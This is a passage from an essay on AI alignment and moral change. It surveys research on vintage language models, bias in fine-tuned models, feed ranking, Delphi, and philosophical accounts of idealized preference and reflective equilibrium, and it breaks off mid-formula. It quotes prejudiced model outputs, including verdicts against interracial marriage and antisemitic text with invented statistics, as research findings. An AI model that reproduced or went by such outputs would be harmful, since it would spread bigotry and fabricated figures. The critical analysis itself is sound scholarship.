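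Even a model whose data include dissenters may not be able to write like one on request. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, including the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and books printed in Bombay and Madras. Many of the questions specify who is answering. One asks how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the correct answer is that of Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist writing in 1922. Basu held that Indians had introduced it themselves before Macaulay wrote his famous minute. One of the wrong answers comes from a colonial commission of 1882, which credited Macaulay.

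When Underwood and colleagues measured which answer each model assigned the highest probability, talkie did better than the other open models they tested. But on questions like the one about Macaulay, it ranked an authentic answer first only about a quarter of the time. When the models wrote their own passages and dialogue, the conversational version of talkie scored 32.9, against 71.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on a scale where authentic passages average about 90. The modern models tended to caricature, sometimes making women in nineteenth-century dialogue exaggeratedly pious.

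The questions test many things besides moral views, but a model that often confuses a nationalist with a colonial commission would probably also confuse an abolitionist with his opponents. Underwood and colleagues add that their test leans towards the experience of elites because it relies on published writing.

### Later facts and modern teachers

Some text written after a model's cutoff gets past the developers' filters. talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and list several of his New Deal laws. It can also give some facts about the Second World War and the division of Germany. An early version of TypewriterLM described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which passed half a century after its cutoff. Luo and colleagues identified library catalogs as the probable cause, because they may date every volume of a long-running series to the year the series began. A recent volume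 of the *Journal of the House of Representatives* had apparently entered the training data dated 1789.

Such leaks are rare. In the test of historical events, neither talkie nor TypewriterLM showed knowledge of more than 1 percent of the events after its cutoff. But a leaked moral attitude is harder to detect than a leaked fact, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their test could miss one. Naming a president who took office after the cutoff can reveal a leak, but most moral views of 1964 already had some supporters in 1913. TypewriterLM could write the same sentence condemning segregation whether it learned to do so from Frederick Douglass or from a misdated book about the civil rights movement.

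Developers also introduce modern influences when they teach a vintage model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on examples drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate how well talkie followed instructions, and trained talkie towards the answers that Claude rated higher. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

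Claude was rating how well talkie followed instructions, not how moral its answers were, but the two are hard to separate. A rater may rate an answer as less helpful because it is cruel. Levine and colleagues accept that this kind of training inevitably makes talkie's behavior anachronistic, and mention that an earlier version answered in listicles after the training. They hope to eventually use vintage models as the raters.

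Luo and colleagues applied a stricter rule to the examples they used to teach TypewriterLM to answer questions. Each answer could contain only words from a period source, apart from a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". This keeps out modern vocabulary, but modern models still helped choose which examples to keep, and they could have shifted the moral balance by discarding offensive passages.

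### talkie's answers to twelve moral questions

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) recorded talkie's answers to twelve moral questions and then studied how an encounter with talkie changed people's view of the past. They adapted eight questions from Gallup polls first conducted between 1936 and 1969, and four from the General Social Survey, an American survey that began in 1972. The questions cover the death penalty, spanking, police permits for guns, euthanasia, abortion, contraception, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, openly gay teachers, interracial marriage, married women's paid work and women in high political office.

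The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence with no moral words in it. In 1936, for example, Gallup asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The new version describes such a woman taking a job and stops at the word "is", which leaves the model to supply a verdict and a reason.

talkie called the death penalty for murderers justifiable, because murder is "so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished". It called spanking a child who misbehaves "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". It called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". On ten of the twelve questions, its answer was on the opposite side from that of GPT-5.5, a modern model.

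These answers look more definite than the models' responses were overall. The researchers randomly sampled 25 answers to each question, and talkie's were divided on spanking and euthanasia. They then chose one answer per question to represent the model, favoring the majority side, so the published answer on spanking doesn't show that many of the others disagreed with it. GPT-5.5 took no position in almost a third of its early answers, so the researchers restricted it to two sides, which accounts for part of the contrast between the models.

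The paper is also inconsistent about which version of talkie gave the answers, describing it as having no instruction tuning in one passage and as instruction-tuned in another. The difference matters because only the instruction-tuned version learned from Claude.

A comparison with real opinion gives only modest support. On the eight questions from Gallup, talkie's majority answer matched the majority in the oldest available poll five times. Coin tosses would do at least that well more than a third of the time. The polls are also an imperfect standard because they were all taken after talkie's cutoff, some of them decades later. Yakura and colleagues treat the agreement as evidence about the model's voice, not as a test against the opinion of 1930.

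### What meeting talkie did to people's view of the past

People tend to believe that morals have declined. In 2023, Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert documented this belief and called it an illusion, because people surveyed in different years gave much the same ratings to the morals of their own time. Yakura and colleagues wanted to know whether talkie would weaken the belief.

The study recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned 121 to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Before learning which model they would use, the participants rated people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago on two seven-point scales. One measured how much those people valued being kind, honest, nice and good, and the other measured how well they lived up to their own values. This distinction is close to the one between what people endorse and what they do.

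Each participant then chatted with the model and played a game in which they guessed how it would complete four of the twelve unfinished sentences. They had up to three attempts at each sentence and received a score after every attempt. After another chat, they completed the same ratings again.

The table shows the average rating of people today minus the average rating of people 100 years ago, so a negative number means participants saw a decline.

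| | talkie, before | talkie, after | GPT-5.5, before | GPT-5.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing goodness | −0.80 | +0.07 | −0.61 | −0.54 |
| Living up to their values | −1.05 | −0.23 | −0.86 | −0.65 |

After meeting talkie, participants on average no longer thought that people today value goodness less than people did a century ago. Almost all of the change came from lower ratings of people 100 years ago, which fell from an average of 5.49 to 4.66, while ratings of people today hardly changed. When asked directly, 61 percent of participants said before meeting talkie that people value goodness less today than a century ago, and 41 percent said so afterwards. In the GPT-5.5 group, the share fell only from 54 to 50 percent.

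Random assignment makes it fairly certain that talkie caused the difference, but it is less clear that participants learned something true. After encountering talkie's output on race, sex and punishment, they lowered their estimate of how much people in 1930 valued kindness and honesty. A person can oppose interracial marriage and still care a great deal about honesty. Participants may reasonably have decided that kindness is worth less when it excludes so many people, but then they were judging the past by their own standard of kindness.

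Participants also became more pessimistic about whether people in 1930 lived up to their values (second row of the table). This is more surprising, because a model trained on published text has little evidence about that. Ratings of people 20 years ago also fell somewhat more in the talkie group, although talkie's training text ends about 75 years before that. Yakura and colleagues suggest that participants who lowered their rating for 1930 adjusted their ratings for the years in between to match. Some participants may also have come away with a worse impression of the past in general.

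The comparison has other weaknesses. The two models differ in size, style and ability as well as in the date of their training text, and participants in the talkie group knew they were talking to a model of the past. Levine and colleagues trained a model with the same design as talkie on modern web text, which would be a better control. Participants also gave their second ratings only minutes after the conversation, so the effect may not last.

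Yakura and colleagues describe such a model as an extension of what people wrote and libraries preserved, a record that overrepresents literate and well-connected people. They warn against treating the model as a person sampled from a historical population. Their experiment therefore does not show what would happen if someone today met a person from 1930. Participants' opinions of their own values changed little, though some became more aware of how much those values depend on the time they live in. One wondered which of our current beliefs future generations will find shocking.

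### Prejudice without being asked

Kocur found that the Polish models readily produced antisemitic text. When he gave them the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the middle-sized model wrote about a stock figure of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The largest model wrote in the style of a demographic report and invented its statistics. Its text gave one province 700,000 foreign Jews but, three lines away, only 82,000 Jews in total. This text is arguably more dangerous because a careless reader could mistake it for research.

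Because that phrase invites hostility, Kocur also tested the largest model on 2,577 neutral openings from period documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The model mentioned such a group in 320 of its continuations, about 12 percent. Kocur read 32 of these, chosen without regard to content, and judged 3 to be prejudiced. If that proportion held for the rest, about 1 percent of all the continuations would be prejudiced, but with so few examples the true rate could easily be a third of that or more than double.

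Kocur tried to extend the count by having five modern language models label a similar set of continuations using his written definition of prejudice. The share labeled prejudiced varied more than sixfold between models. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a modern model to remove prejudice from old text, because the result would depend heavily on which model they used.

### Seven decades of bestsellers

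Other researchers start with a modern model and train it further on text from one period. *ProgressGym* does this for each century, as part of an attempt to train machines to follow moral change. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues did it by decade in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025), using 593 popular novels published from 1950 to 2019. They gave each model sentences to complete, such as one about the CEO of a company where the narrator has a job interview, and collected 50 completions of each. GPT-4 then sorted the completions by the kind of person they described.

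A version of Meta's Llama 3 further trained on novels from the 1950s made the CEO a woman in 8 percent of its completions, and the version for the 2010s did so in 22 percent. When a woman talked about her fiancé, the share of completions that described a same-sex couple rose from 2 to 12 percent. But the share that made a mathematician black fell from 28 to 6 percent, and the share that blamed a Muslim for defacing a monument rose from 22 to 48 percent. These results suggest that an AI system that updated its values with each decade's bestsellers would have become fairer to women and more hostile to Muslims.

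However, the percentages are imprecise because each completion counts for 2 percentage points. The number of completions with female CEOs, for example, rose from four to eleven. The figure for Muslims also rose unevenly, reaching 34 percent in the 1960s and then falling to 18 percent in the 1970s.

The larger difficulty is that a modern model has already been trained on text about the present. Madhusudan and colleagues attribute the results mainly to the novels, because three different starting models became more alike after training on them. But when they applied an older method that relies only on words in the text, they could not analyze CEOs in the novels of the 1950s, because the role did not appear there. Their own method still gives an answer, which they count as an advantage. That answer must come at least partly from the model's earlier training, or from extrapolating from how the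 novels describe other men and women. Bestsellers of the 1950s also seem unlikely to have contained enough black mathematicians to explain the 28 percent.

### Measuring moral sentiment without a chatbot

Researchers can also measure attitudes in old text directly. *Text-Based Inference of Moral Sentiment Change* (Xie et al., 2019) represented each word by the words that appeared near it in a given period, then compared it with lists of words for virtues and vices. The paper used this method to trace sentiment towards slavery, democracy and other concepts over two centuries. The method first estimates whether writers of a period treated a concept as a moral matter, then whether they treated it as good or bad, and finally which moral concern it raised, such as harm or fairness.

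The first step is useful for studying the history of slavery because it could reveal a period in which writers did not see slavery as a moral issue. Tracy Isaacs explains some past wrongs by this kind of failure to see a moral issue. The step also gives results for a whole period at once and needs no conversation, so modern raters can't influence the answers.

The method's weakness is that it measures word use rather than moral views. Critics of slavery used the word "slavery" constantly, while many slaveholders preferred to write of their "servants" or their "domestic institutions". A rise in abolitionist writing could therefore make "slavery" look worse even if no slaveholder had changed his mind. Calhoun's speech would distort the results further, since he mentioned evil repeatedly to deny that slavery was one.

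### Could a vintage model reach later moral views?

If a model trained on the text of 1750 could work out on its own that slavery was wrong, its developers would have less reason to worry about the morals of its data. Levine and colleagues suggest a similar test for science, in which a vintage model tries to come up with inventions and discoveries made after its cutoff, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's theory of computing machines. talkie's achievements are still modest. In one programming exercise, it was shown a function that encodes a message and changed a plus sign to a minus to write the decoding function.

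A moral version of this test would be harder to design. Testers can check whether a helicopter flies, but they would have to judge a moral conclusion by comparing it with their own opinions. If the two matched, a moral realist could call the conclusion a discovery, while an anti-realist could say only that the model had anticipated what people would later think.

It would also be hard to tell whether a model had reasoned its way to a moral view or was repeating one. Aristotle recorded objections to slavery in the fourth century BC, so if a model trained only on texts from before 1750 condemned slavery, it might just be repeating a minority view in its training data. The best test cases would be moral views that nobody had yet written down, and those are rare. A single misdated book could spoil the result, as the Civil Rights Act example shows.

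In their final chats, some participants in the Time Machine study informally tried something like this by pointing out that talkie endorsed equality in the abstract but not in its judgments of particular groups. Patrick Henry had noticed a similar inconsistency in his own country. A concession from talkie would have been weak evidence of moral reasoning, because developers train conversational models to be agreeable. Yakura and colleagues were measuring changes in the participants, not in talkie.

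## What it means to endorse a practice

Alexander Hamilton condemned dueling but fought a duel, and Patrick Henry condemned slavery but bought slaves. John C. Calhoun, by contrast, called slavery good and acted accordingly. Engineers who want an AI system to follow what people endorse rather than what they do must first define endorsement. It could mean what people say they approve of, which of their own desires they want to act on, or what they would choose if they knew more and thought clearly. The same person can endorse a practice under one of these definitions but not under another.

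### Wanting to want something

Stated judgments are the easiest to collect, but people can make them without giving anything up, as Henry did in his letter. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) describes a way to examine what lies behind such statements.

A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, which *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) expresses as "A wants to want to X." A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work. If the person also wants the desire to concentrate to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who wants to crave a drug, to understand addicted patients better,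 but does not want to take it.

Frankfurt also compared two addicts. Both crave the drug and also desire not to take it. The unwilling addict wants the desire not to take it to prevail, while the "wanton" addict has no preference about which desire prevails. An observer would see both of them take the drug.

Henry sounds like the unwilling addict when he writes of being "drawn along". But an addict may be unable to stop, and Henry could have freed his slaves at any time in the last seventeen years of his life. He may have wanted only to have the desire to free them, without wanting to act on it, and his letter is consistent with either reading.

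Hamilton, by contrast, weighed his reasons and, as far as anyone can tell, wanted his concern for honor and future influence to win on this occasion. In Frankfurt's sense, he endorsed accepting the challenge, though he condemned dueling. A person can endorse taking part in a practice, given that everyone else keeps it up, without endorsing the practice itself. A father might stand by his decision to send his daughter to the mill and still vote to ban child labor. A machine given only his view of that decision would learn how to help him this week, but not that he wanted child labor banned.

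Calhoun apparently had no such conflict and wanted to be the slaveholder he was. Frankfurt's theory gives no reason to object, since Frankfurt noted that second-order volitions need not express a moral stance.

It is also unclear why the higher desire should prevail. In Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps a man named Jim escape from slavery. Huck has been taught that this is theft, thinks himself wicked for doing it, and wishes he could want to turn Jim in. Unlike Henry, whose conduct was worse than his principles, Huck acts better than his. A machine that followed Huck's conduct would help Jim escape, and one that followed the desires he wanted to have would help return Jim to his owner.

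### What a better-informed slaveholder would choose

Calhoun made false factual claims, so perhaps the machine should estimate what he would have endorsed without them. Several philosophers have tried to define this kind of idealized choice exactly.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person, with unlimited powers of imagination, would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make this worse, so the fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead.

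Railton's improved self gives advice rather than an example to imitate. Michael Smith showed why this matters in *The Moral Problem* (1994), using the case of a squash player who has just lost badly and feels like hitting his opponent. A fully rational player would walk over and shake hands. But the angry player will lose control if he walks over, so his rational self would advise him to leave at once. A machine that helped people imitate their better selves would have him walk over anyway.

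Full information would have changed Hamilton's choice, because he would have known that Burr would kill him, leaving him no influence in future crises. But even an enthusiastic duelist would have stayed home if he had known he would be killed. To find out whether Hamilton endorsed dueling, the machine would have to give him some facts and withhold others.

Henry already accepted the argument against slavery, so further argument would have added little. Brandt's vivid picturing might have had more effect. If Henry had been made to imagine every day what it was like to be sold, the inconvenience of living without slaves might have seemed smaller.

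Whether the facts would have changed Calhoun's mind depends on why he believed what he did. They might have if he sincerely thought that slaves were better off than European paupers. If he would still have cared more about his own class, Railton's definition identifies only what was good for Calhoun. Railton used a separate standard for moral rightness, which counts everyone's interests equally. By that standard, slavery was wrong whatever Calhoun would have wanted.

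Smith thought that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. If so, a rational Calhoun would have agreed with a rational Frederick Douglass. Smith accepted that if fully rational people would not converge, there are no moral facts of the kind he was describing, but nobody can test whether they would.

Realists and anti-realists can both use idealized choice, but in different ways. A realist can treat it as evidence of what is right, because a well-informed person is more likely to notice that slavery is wrong. Many anti-realists think it is what makes something valuable for a person. On that view, an informed and consistent Calhoun who still approved of slavery would have made no mistake by his own standards, though other people would still have had good reason, by theirs, to stop him.

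### Objections to the ideal chooser

David Sobel and Connie Rosati, in papers from 1994 and 1995, doubted that anyone could have full information about how to live. To compare lives properly, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside, and some kinds of experience exclude others. Sobel's example is an Amish life, part of which is not knowing what the alternatives are like. Someone who has lived as a banker can't experience that lack of knowledge. Similarly, a planter who spent a month in the fields, knowing he would go home afterwards, would not learn what it was like to be born there with no prospect of leaving.

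A defender can reply that choosers need to know far less than everything. Calhoun did not have to feel exactly what his slaves felt to learn that they would leave if they could. This reply seems right for slavery, where a few facts largely settle the question. It helps less with choices between whole ways of life, and someone still has to decide which facts are relevant.

Even if a person could have full information, the fully informed version might have little in common with their actual self. Sobel suggested that an ideal adviser might see the actual person's life much as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and want it to end. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, which he describes as something like happiness and something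 like abstract jazz. Carlsmith could make a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith has no independent way to tell whether galaxy Joe understands more than he does or has gone mad.

Railton's version partly meets this objection, because the improved self gives advice about what to want in the actual person's position. Another remedy is to improve people in small steps, each of which the person at the previous step would approve. Henry, for example, would have approved of becoming slightly braver. But small steps can add up to any change, including the one from the regretful slaveholders of Henry's generation to the proud slaveholders of Calhoun's.

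The hardest objection is that what a person ends up endorsing may depend on the order in which they learn things and how they learn them. David Velleman pointed out that people can picture the same facts through words, diagrams or images, and may react differently to each. British abolitionists knew this when they printed a plan of the slave ship *Brooks* with its captives drawn in rows, though figures for the ship's capacity were already available.

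Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right setup and finds problems with all of them:

- Designers could pick a procedure that is best regardless of anyone's attitudes. Full information is the obvious candidate, but it doesn't settle how to weigh conflicting values, or whether to read a truthful novel that turns its readers into egoists.
- They could use the procedure the person now prefers. But people may be torn about this, or prefer a bad one. Calhoun's preferred way of reflecting on slavery would presumably have left out the antislavery petitions.
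- They could use the procedure the person would prefer after idealization. This is circular, and too easy to satisfy, since someone brainwashed into a new set of values will usually approve of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith's most hopeful reply is that many reasonable ways of idealizing a person may agree on the important points, even if they disagree on others. For example, few of his own possible selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks. Perhaps few better-informed versions of a typical planter would have defended slavery. If a person's possible selves disagreed, Carlsmith thinks the actual person would still have to choose which to listen to, with no final authority to consult.

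### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied idealized choice to the whole of humanity. He starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's "volition" is to have box B, even though his decision is to take box A. In Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI would use information about people's minds to predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, had better characters and had developed further together. It would then act where these predicted wishes agreed.

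Yudkowsky names three things that would make a prediction of what someone would want less trustworthy. "Spread" is unpredictability. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, such as Henry's wish to keep people enslaved when he thought he had no right to. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. Henry's distance from emancipation was short, because he would have agreed at once that it was right.

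Calhoun's case resembles another of Yudkowsky's examples. Fred plans to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, so he would reject the plan if he hated Steve less. If Calhoun's theory was a cover for his financial interest, and he would have been ashamed of that motive, his extrapolated volition might likewise have opposed slavery. If he would not have been ashamed, extrapolation could not have corrected his view in this way.

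Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. This would have helped enslaved people, who were about one American in six in 1800. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to be quicker to prevent things than to bring them about. Slavery shows that this distinction is hard to apply, because a planter would have described emancipation as a drastic new intervention, while an enslaved person would have described it as making someone stop.

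The proposal was meant to allow for moral growth. Yudkowsky expected people to discover that some common practice of today is a crime that, like slavery, "seemed to us like a normal and harmless institution". Such growth makes the AI's work hard to check. He thinks that if Americans of 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have doubted abolition if it led there. An inspector from 1800 might therefore have switched off an AI that was working correctly, but without an inspector, nobody would have caught one that was failing. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but he left open whether to do so.

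The proposal was never finished. Yudkowsky declared parts of it obsolete two days after writing them, including the rules about weighing agreement, and said that he might abandon the whole idea within a year. The objections to the ideal chooser also apply to it, on a larger scale. It addresses the problem of the setup by letting the extrapolated people redesign the procedure, but their redesign can be trusted only if the programmers' first version is good enough.

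### Advice for Archimedes

Yudkowsky looked for that first version by asking what advice he would give to terrorists who were building such a machine and sincerely feared getting it wrong. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless, because they would tell him to adopt theirs. He wanted advice that each side would be glad to see the other follow.

In *Archimedes’s Chronophone* (2007), he turned this into a puzzle about the past. The chronophone is a telephone to Archimedes, the Greek mathematician of the third century BC, but it transmits the way of thinking behind a caller's words instead of the words. A caller who recommends votes for women is repeating what their own culture considers wise politics, so Archimedes hears what his culture considers wise, which is to install a virtuous tyrant. A caller who gives an ingenious argument for equality knew the conclusion beforehand and looked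 for reasons, so Archimedes hears ingenious reasons for the privileges of rich landowners.

Slavery is the central example. Anyone today can think of arguments against it, but the first people to oppose it can't have come to that view by looking for such arguments, since anyone who wants them already opposes slavery. They must have been thinking in some other way, and the puzzle is to find that way of thinking and use it now. In the follow-up, *Chronophone Motivations*, Yudkowsky explains that the purpose is to find methods that work when nobody knows the conclusion in advance.

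The same test applies to value-learning methods. Engineers in 1800 could follow the instruction "Train the machine on the judgments of respectable raters" as written, and their machine would approve of slavery. "Train it to oppose slavery" would instead become, for them, an instruction to train it on the moral certainties of 1800.

The original post suggests that a caller's genuine doubts about their own culture's methods might reach Archimedes as doubts about his. Such doubt is good advice but not sufficient, since Calhoun's generation doubted Henry's view of slavery and replaced it with a worse one. The test is also imprecise, because nothing determines which description of a caller's thinking the chronophone transmits. One reader objected that there is no unique way to match our rationalizations with those of the past. The chronophone is therefore more useful for rejecting methods that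 only repeat a culture's current views than for choosing among the rest.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Nobody can measure what an idealized person would choose, but researchers have measured how far conduct differs from stated judgment. Social media is a good place to study this difference because social media companies' ranking algorithms learn from conduct. They predict which posts a user will reply to, share or linger over, and show more of them.

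In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 American users of Twitter, now X, over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm chose for each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

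The table gives the difference between the algorithm's choices and the latest tweets in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings ordinarily varied.

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Feeling towards the other side after reading | −0.17 |
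| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the site for longer, which suggested that users preferred its choices. When asked, though, users barely preferred its choices overall and liked its political choices slightly less, the opposite of what their conduct suggested.

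Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what the person had said they wanted. The new list was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets by the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Participants had apparently asked for politeness towards themselves, much as Calhoun had asked of the Senate.

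The new list drew on only twenty tweets, half of them picked by the algorithm, so it may have included few civil posts from opponents. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study did not follow them over time.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later study, suggests why the algorithm goes wrong. It compared the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held. According to Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the survey covered 19 values, ranging from humility to hedonism, and the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers explain in Fast Company Middle East that the algorithm gives a rare reply much more weight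 than many likes, and that people tend to reply to posts they object to. The algorithm therefore counts an objection as a reason to show more such posts, which is a real case of the reversed sign that made the duelists' motives so hard to infer.

Companies could ask users what they value. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users set the importance of different values. It reports experiments with 141 and 250 people in which the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from the usual feeds. According to Stanford's account, Epstein warns that such feeds could end up echoing people's tastes. A system can follow users' stated values instead of their behavior without improving those values.

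### Delphi

Delphi, an AI system from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from stated moral judgments alone. Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues released it in October 2021 and published a revised account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They trained a language model on about 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, mostly by American crowd workers, and it learned to answer new questions with verdicts such as "it's rude" or "it's okay".

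Judges agreed with about 92 percent of Delphi's answers in the first tests, compared with about 52 percent for GPT-3, then one of the strongest language models. Delphi also accounted for circumstances. It labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as okay, and killing one to please your child as wrong. A system that learned only from conduct would have had to infer these distinctions from how people treated bears.

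Members of the public soon found that Delphi rated genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy, and being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. Its developers reported that it had pervasive biases and little awareness of other cultures. They experimented with correcting it by adding explicit moral rules, which somebody again had to choose.

Zeerak Talat and colleagues made a more basic criticism. Delphi's developers said that it described people's moral judgments and did not prescribe any. But the system reduced many people's disagreements to one answer, and "it's wrong" reads as a verdict, not as a report of what crowd workers thought. Reporting how many raters agreed could have reduced this problem, but the raters could still have been wrong.

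A system like Delphi built in 1800 would have been better than one that learned from plantation records. Raters who owned slaves might have condemned whipping a slave for amusement, so the system would have learned to condemn cruelty that appeared as routine in the records. But the same raters would probably have approved of whipping a slave for running away. The system would have learned the standards by which slaveholders criticized one another, and those standards permitted slavery.

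### What the machine should aim at

The table shows how much depends on this choice by applying Gabriel's six possible targets for an AI system to a machine that works for Patrick Henry.

| Target | What the machine would do for Henry |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Buy the people he tells it to buy |
| Expressed intentions | Buy people suited to the work he has in mind |
| Revealed preferences | Keep his household supplied with slaves |
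| Informed preferences | Perhaps help him free them |
| Interests | Whatever is best for Henry, which may be to keep them |
| Values | Free them by his own standards, but not by those of most Virginia planters |

Gabriel thinks designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. He doesn't think designers can infer these principles directly from people's choices, or that they should try to identify the true morality. He discusses three ways to find such principles: existing agreement across cultures, such as support for human rights; voting and similar procedures; and John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing what position they will have in society.

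The veil of ignorance would have worked best in 1800. Calhoun would have had to decide whether to allow slavery without knowing whether he would be a senator or a field hand, and Lincoln's remark that nobody wanted to be a slave himself suggests that Calhoun would have decided against it. But the veil works because it requires treating slaves and senators as equals, and Calhoun could have rejected it for that reason.

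In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that preferences are the wrong target, however well informed. They say people usually construct preferences from values and reasons when they face a choice, so a ranking of options leaves out most of what matters. A ranking that puts accepting the challenge above refusing it omits everything in Hamilton's statement. They also deny that a rational person must be able to rank every pair of options. Hamilton may have had no fixed way to weigh his religion against his honor, in which case a machine that attributed one to him would have made it up.

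"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than human preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the role should help negotiate those standards. This explains well why a decent assistant would refuse some requests that its user sincerely endorses. But a role can be part of a wrongful practice. A slave trader's clerk in 1800 could keep accurate books, protect his employer's secrets and deal honestly with customers. The enslaved people listed in those books had a greater stake in his work than anyone, and standards negotiated without them would only have made him more reliable at serving the slave trade.

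## Whether reflective equilibrium would have condemned slavery

Nobody can consult a fully informed version of a slaveholder, but a real person can use reflective equilibrium. They compare their moral judgments with general principles and with what they know about the world, and revise whatever doesn't fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and many philosophers use it without naming it. A planter in the 1830s could have used it too. He had two main ways to make his beliefs fit together, and only one of them would have led him to condemn slavery.

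### From logic to ethics

The method began in logic, when the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked in 1955 what justifies our rules of reasoning. He answered that we test the rules against the inferences we accept, and the inferences against the rules. For example, a gambler may feel sure that red is due after a long run of black. But he also accepts the rule that each spin of a roulette wheel is independent of the earlier ones. He gives up the hunch because that rule explains many other inferences he trusts. If the rule had conflicted with too many inferences he could not give up, he would have rejected the rule instead.

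John Rawls brought the method into ethics and gave it its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It has four steps:

1. Collect moral judgments and keep only the considered ones. For Rawls, these are judgments that people make when they are reasonably well informed, calm, and not in a position to gain or lose by the answer.
2. Look for principles that would explain those judgments.
3. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, revise whichever seems less credible.
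4. Repeat until nothing needs to change, and start again if a new argument or fact turns up.

When a principle conflicts with a judgment about a particular case, people can revise either one. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) gives an example from Rawls in which the judgment that nobody may override a person's freedom of conscience is a reason to reject the principle that the majority's will is always just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* (2003) gives an example of revising a judgment. People who think that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race may change their minds when they notice that everybody ages but nobody changes race, so a rule about age, applied over whole lifetimes, can treat everyone alike.

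Norman Daniels, who developed the method further in 1979, distinguished a narrow form from a wide one. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person fits principles to their judgments and smooths out irregularities in those judgments. In wide reflective equilibrium, they also consider rival moral theories, the arguments for them, and background theories about people and society. A planter could have reached the narrow kind by making his existing opinions consistent, but to reach the wide kind he would have had to read the Quakers' arguments against slavery and find out how free black people lived.

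Daniels added that background theories need support that doesn't depend on the moral judgments they are used to defend. If a planter believes that black people cannot manage without masters only because he already thinks slavery is right, that belief adds nothing to his case. Samuel Cartwright's claim that enslaved people ran away because of a mental disease would probably have failed this test.

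### What the method maximizes

"Fitting together" is vague, and critics have doubted that it means anything definite. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, gave it an exact meaning in a model that a computer can run. The model describes a person by the judgments they hold and the theory, or set of principles, they use to explain them. It then gives the combination a score:

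Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Account is how well the theory matches the person's current judgments. Systematicity is how much the theory settles with few principles. Faithfulness is how many of the person's starting judgments survive. Each equals 1 − x², where x measures what has gone wrong:

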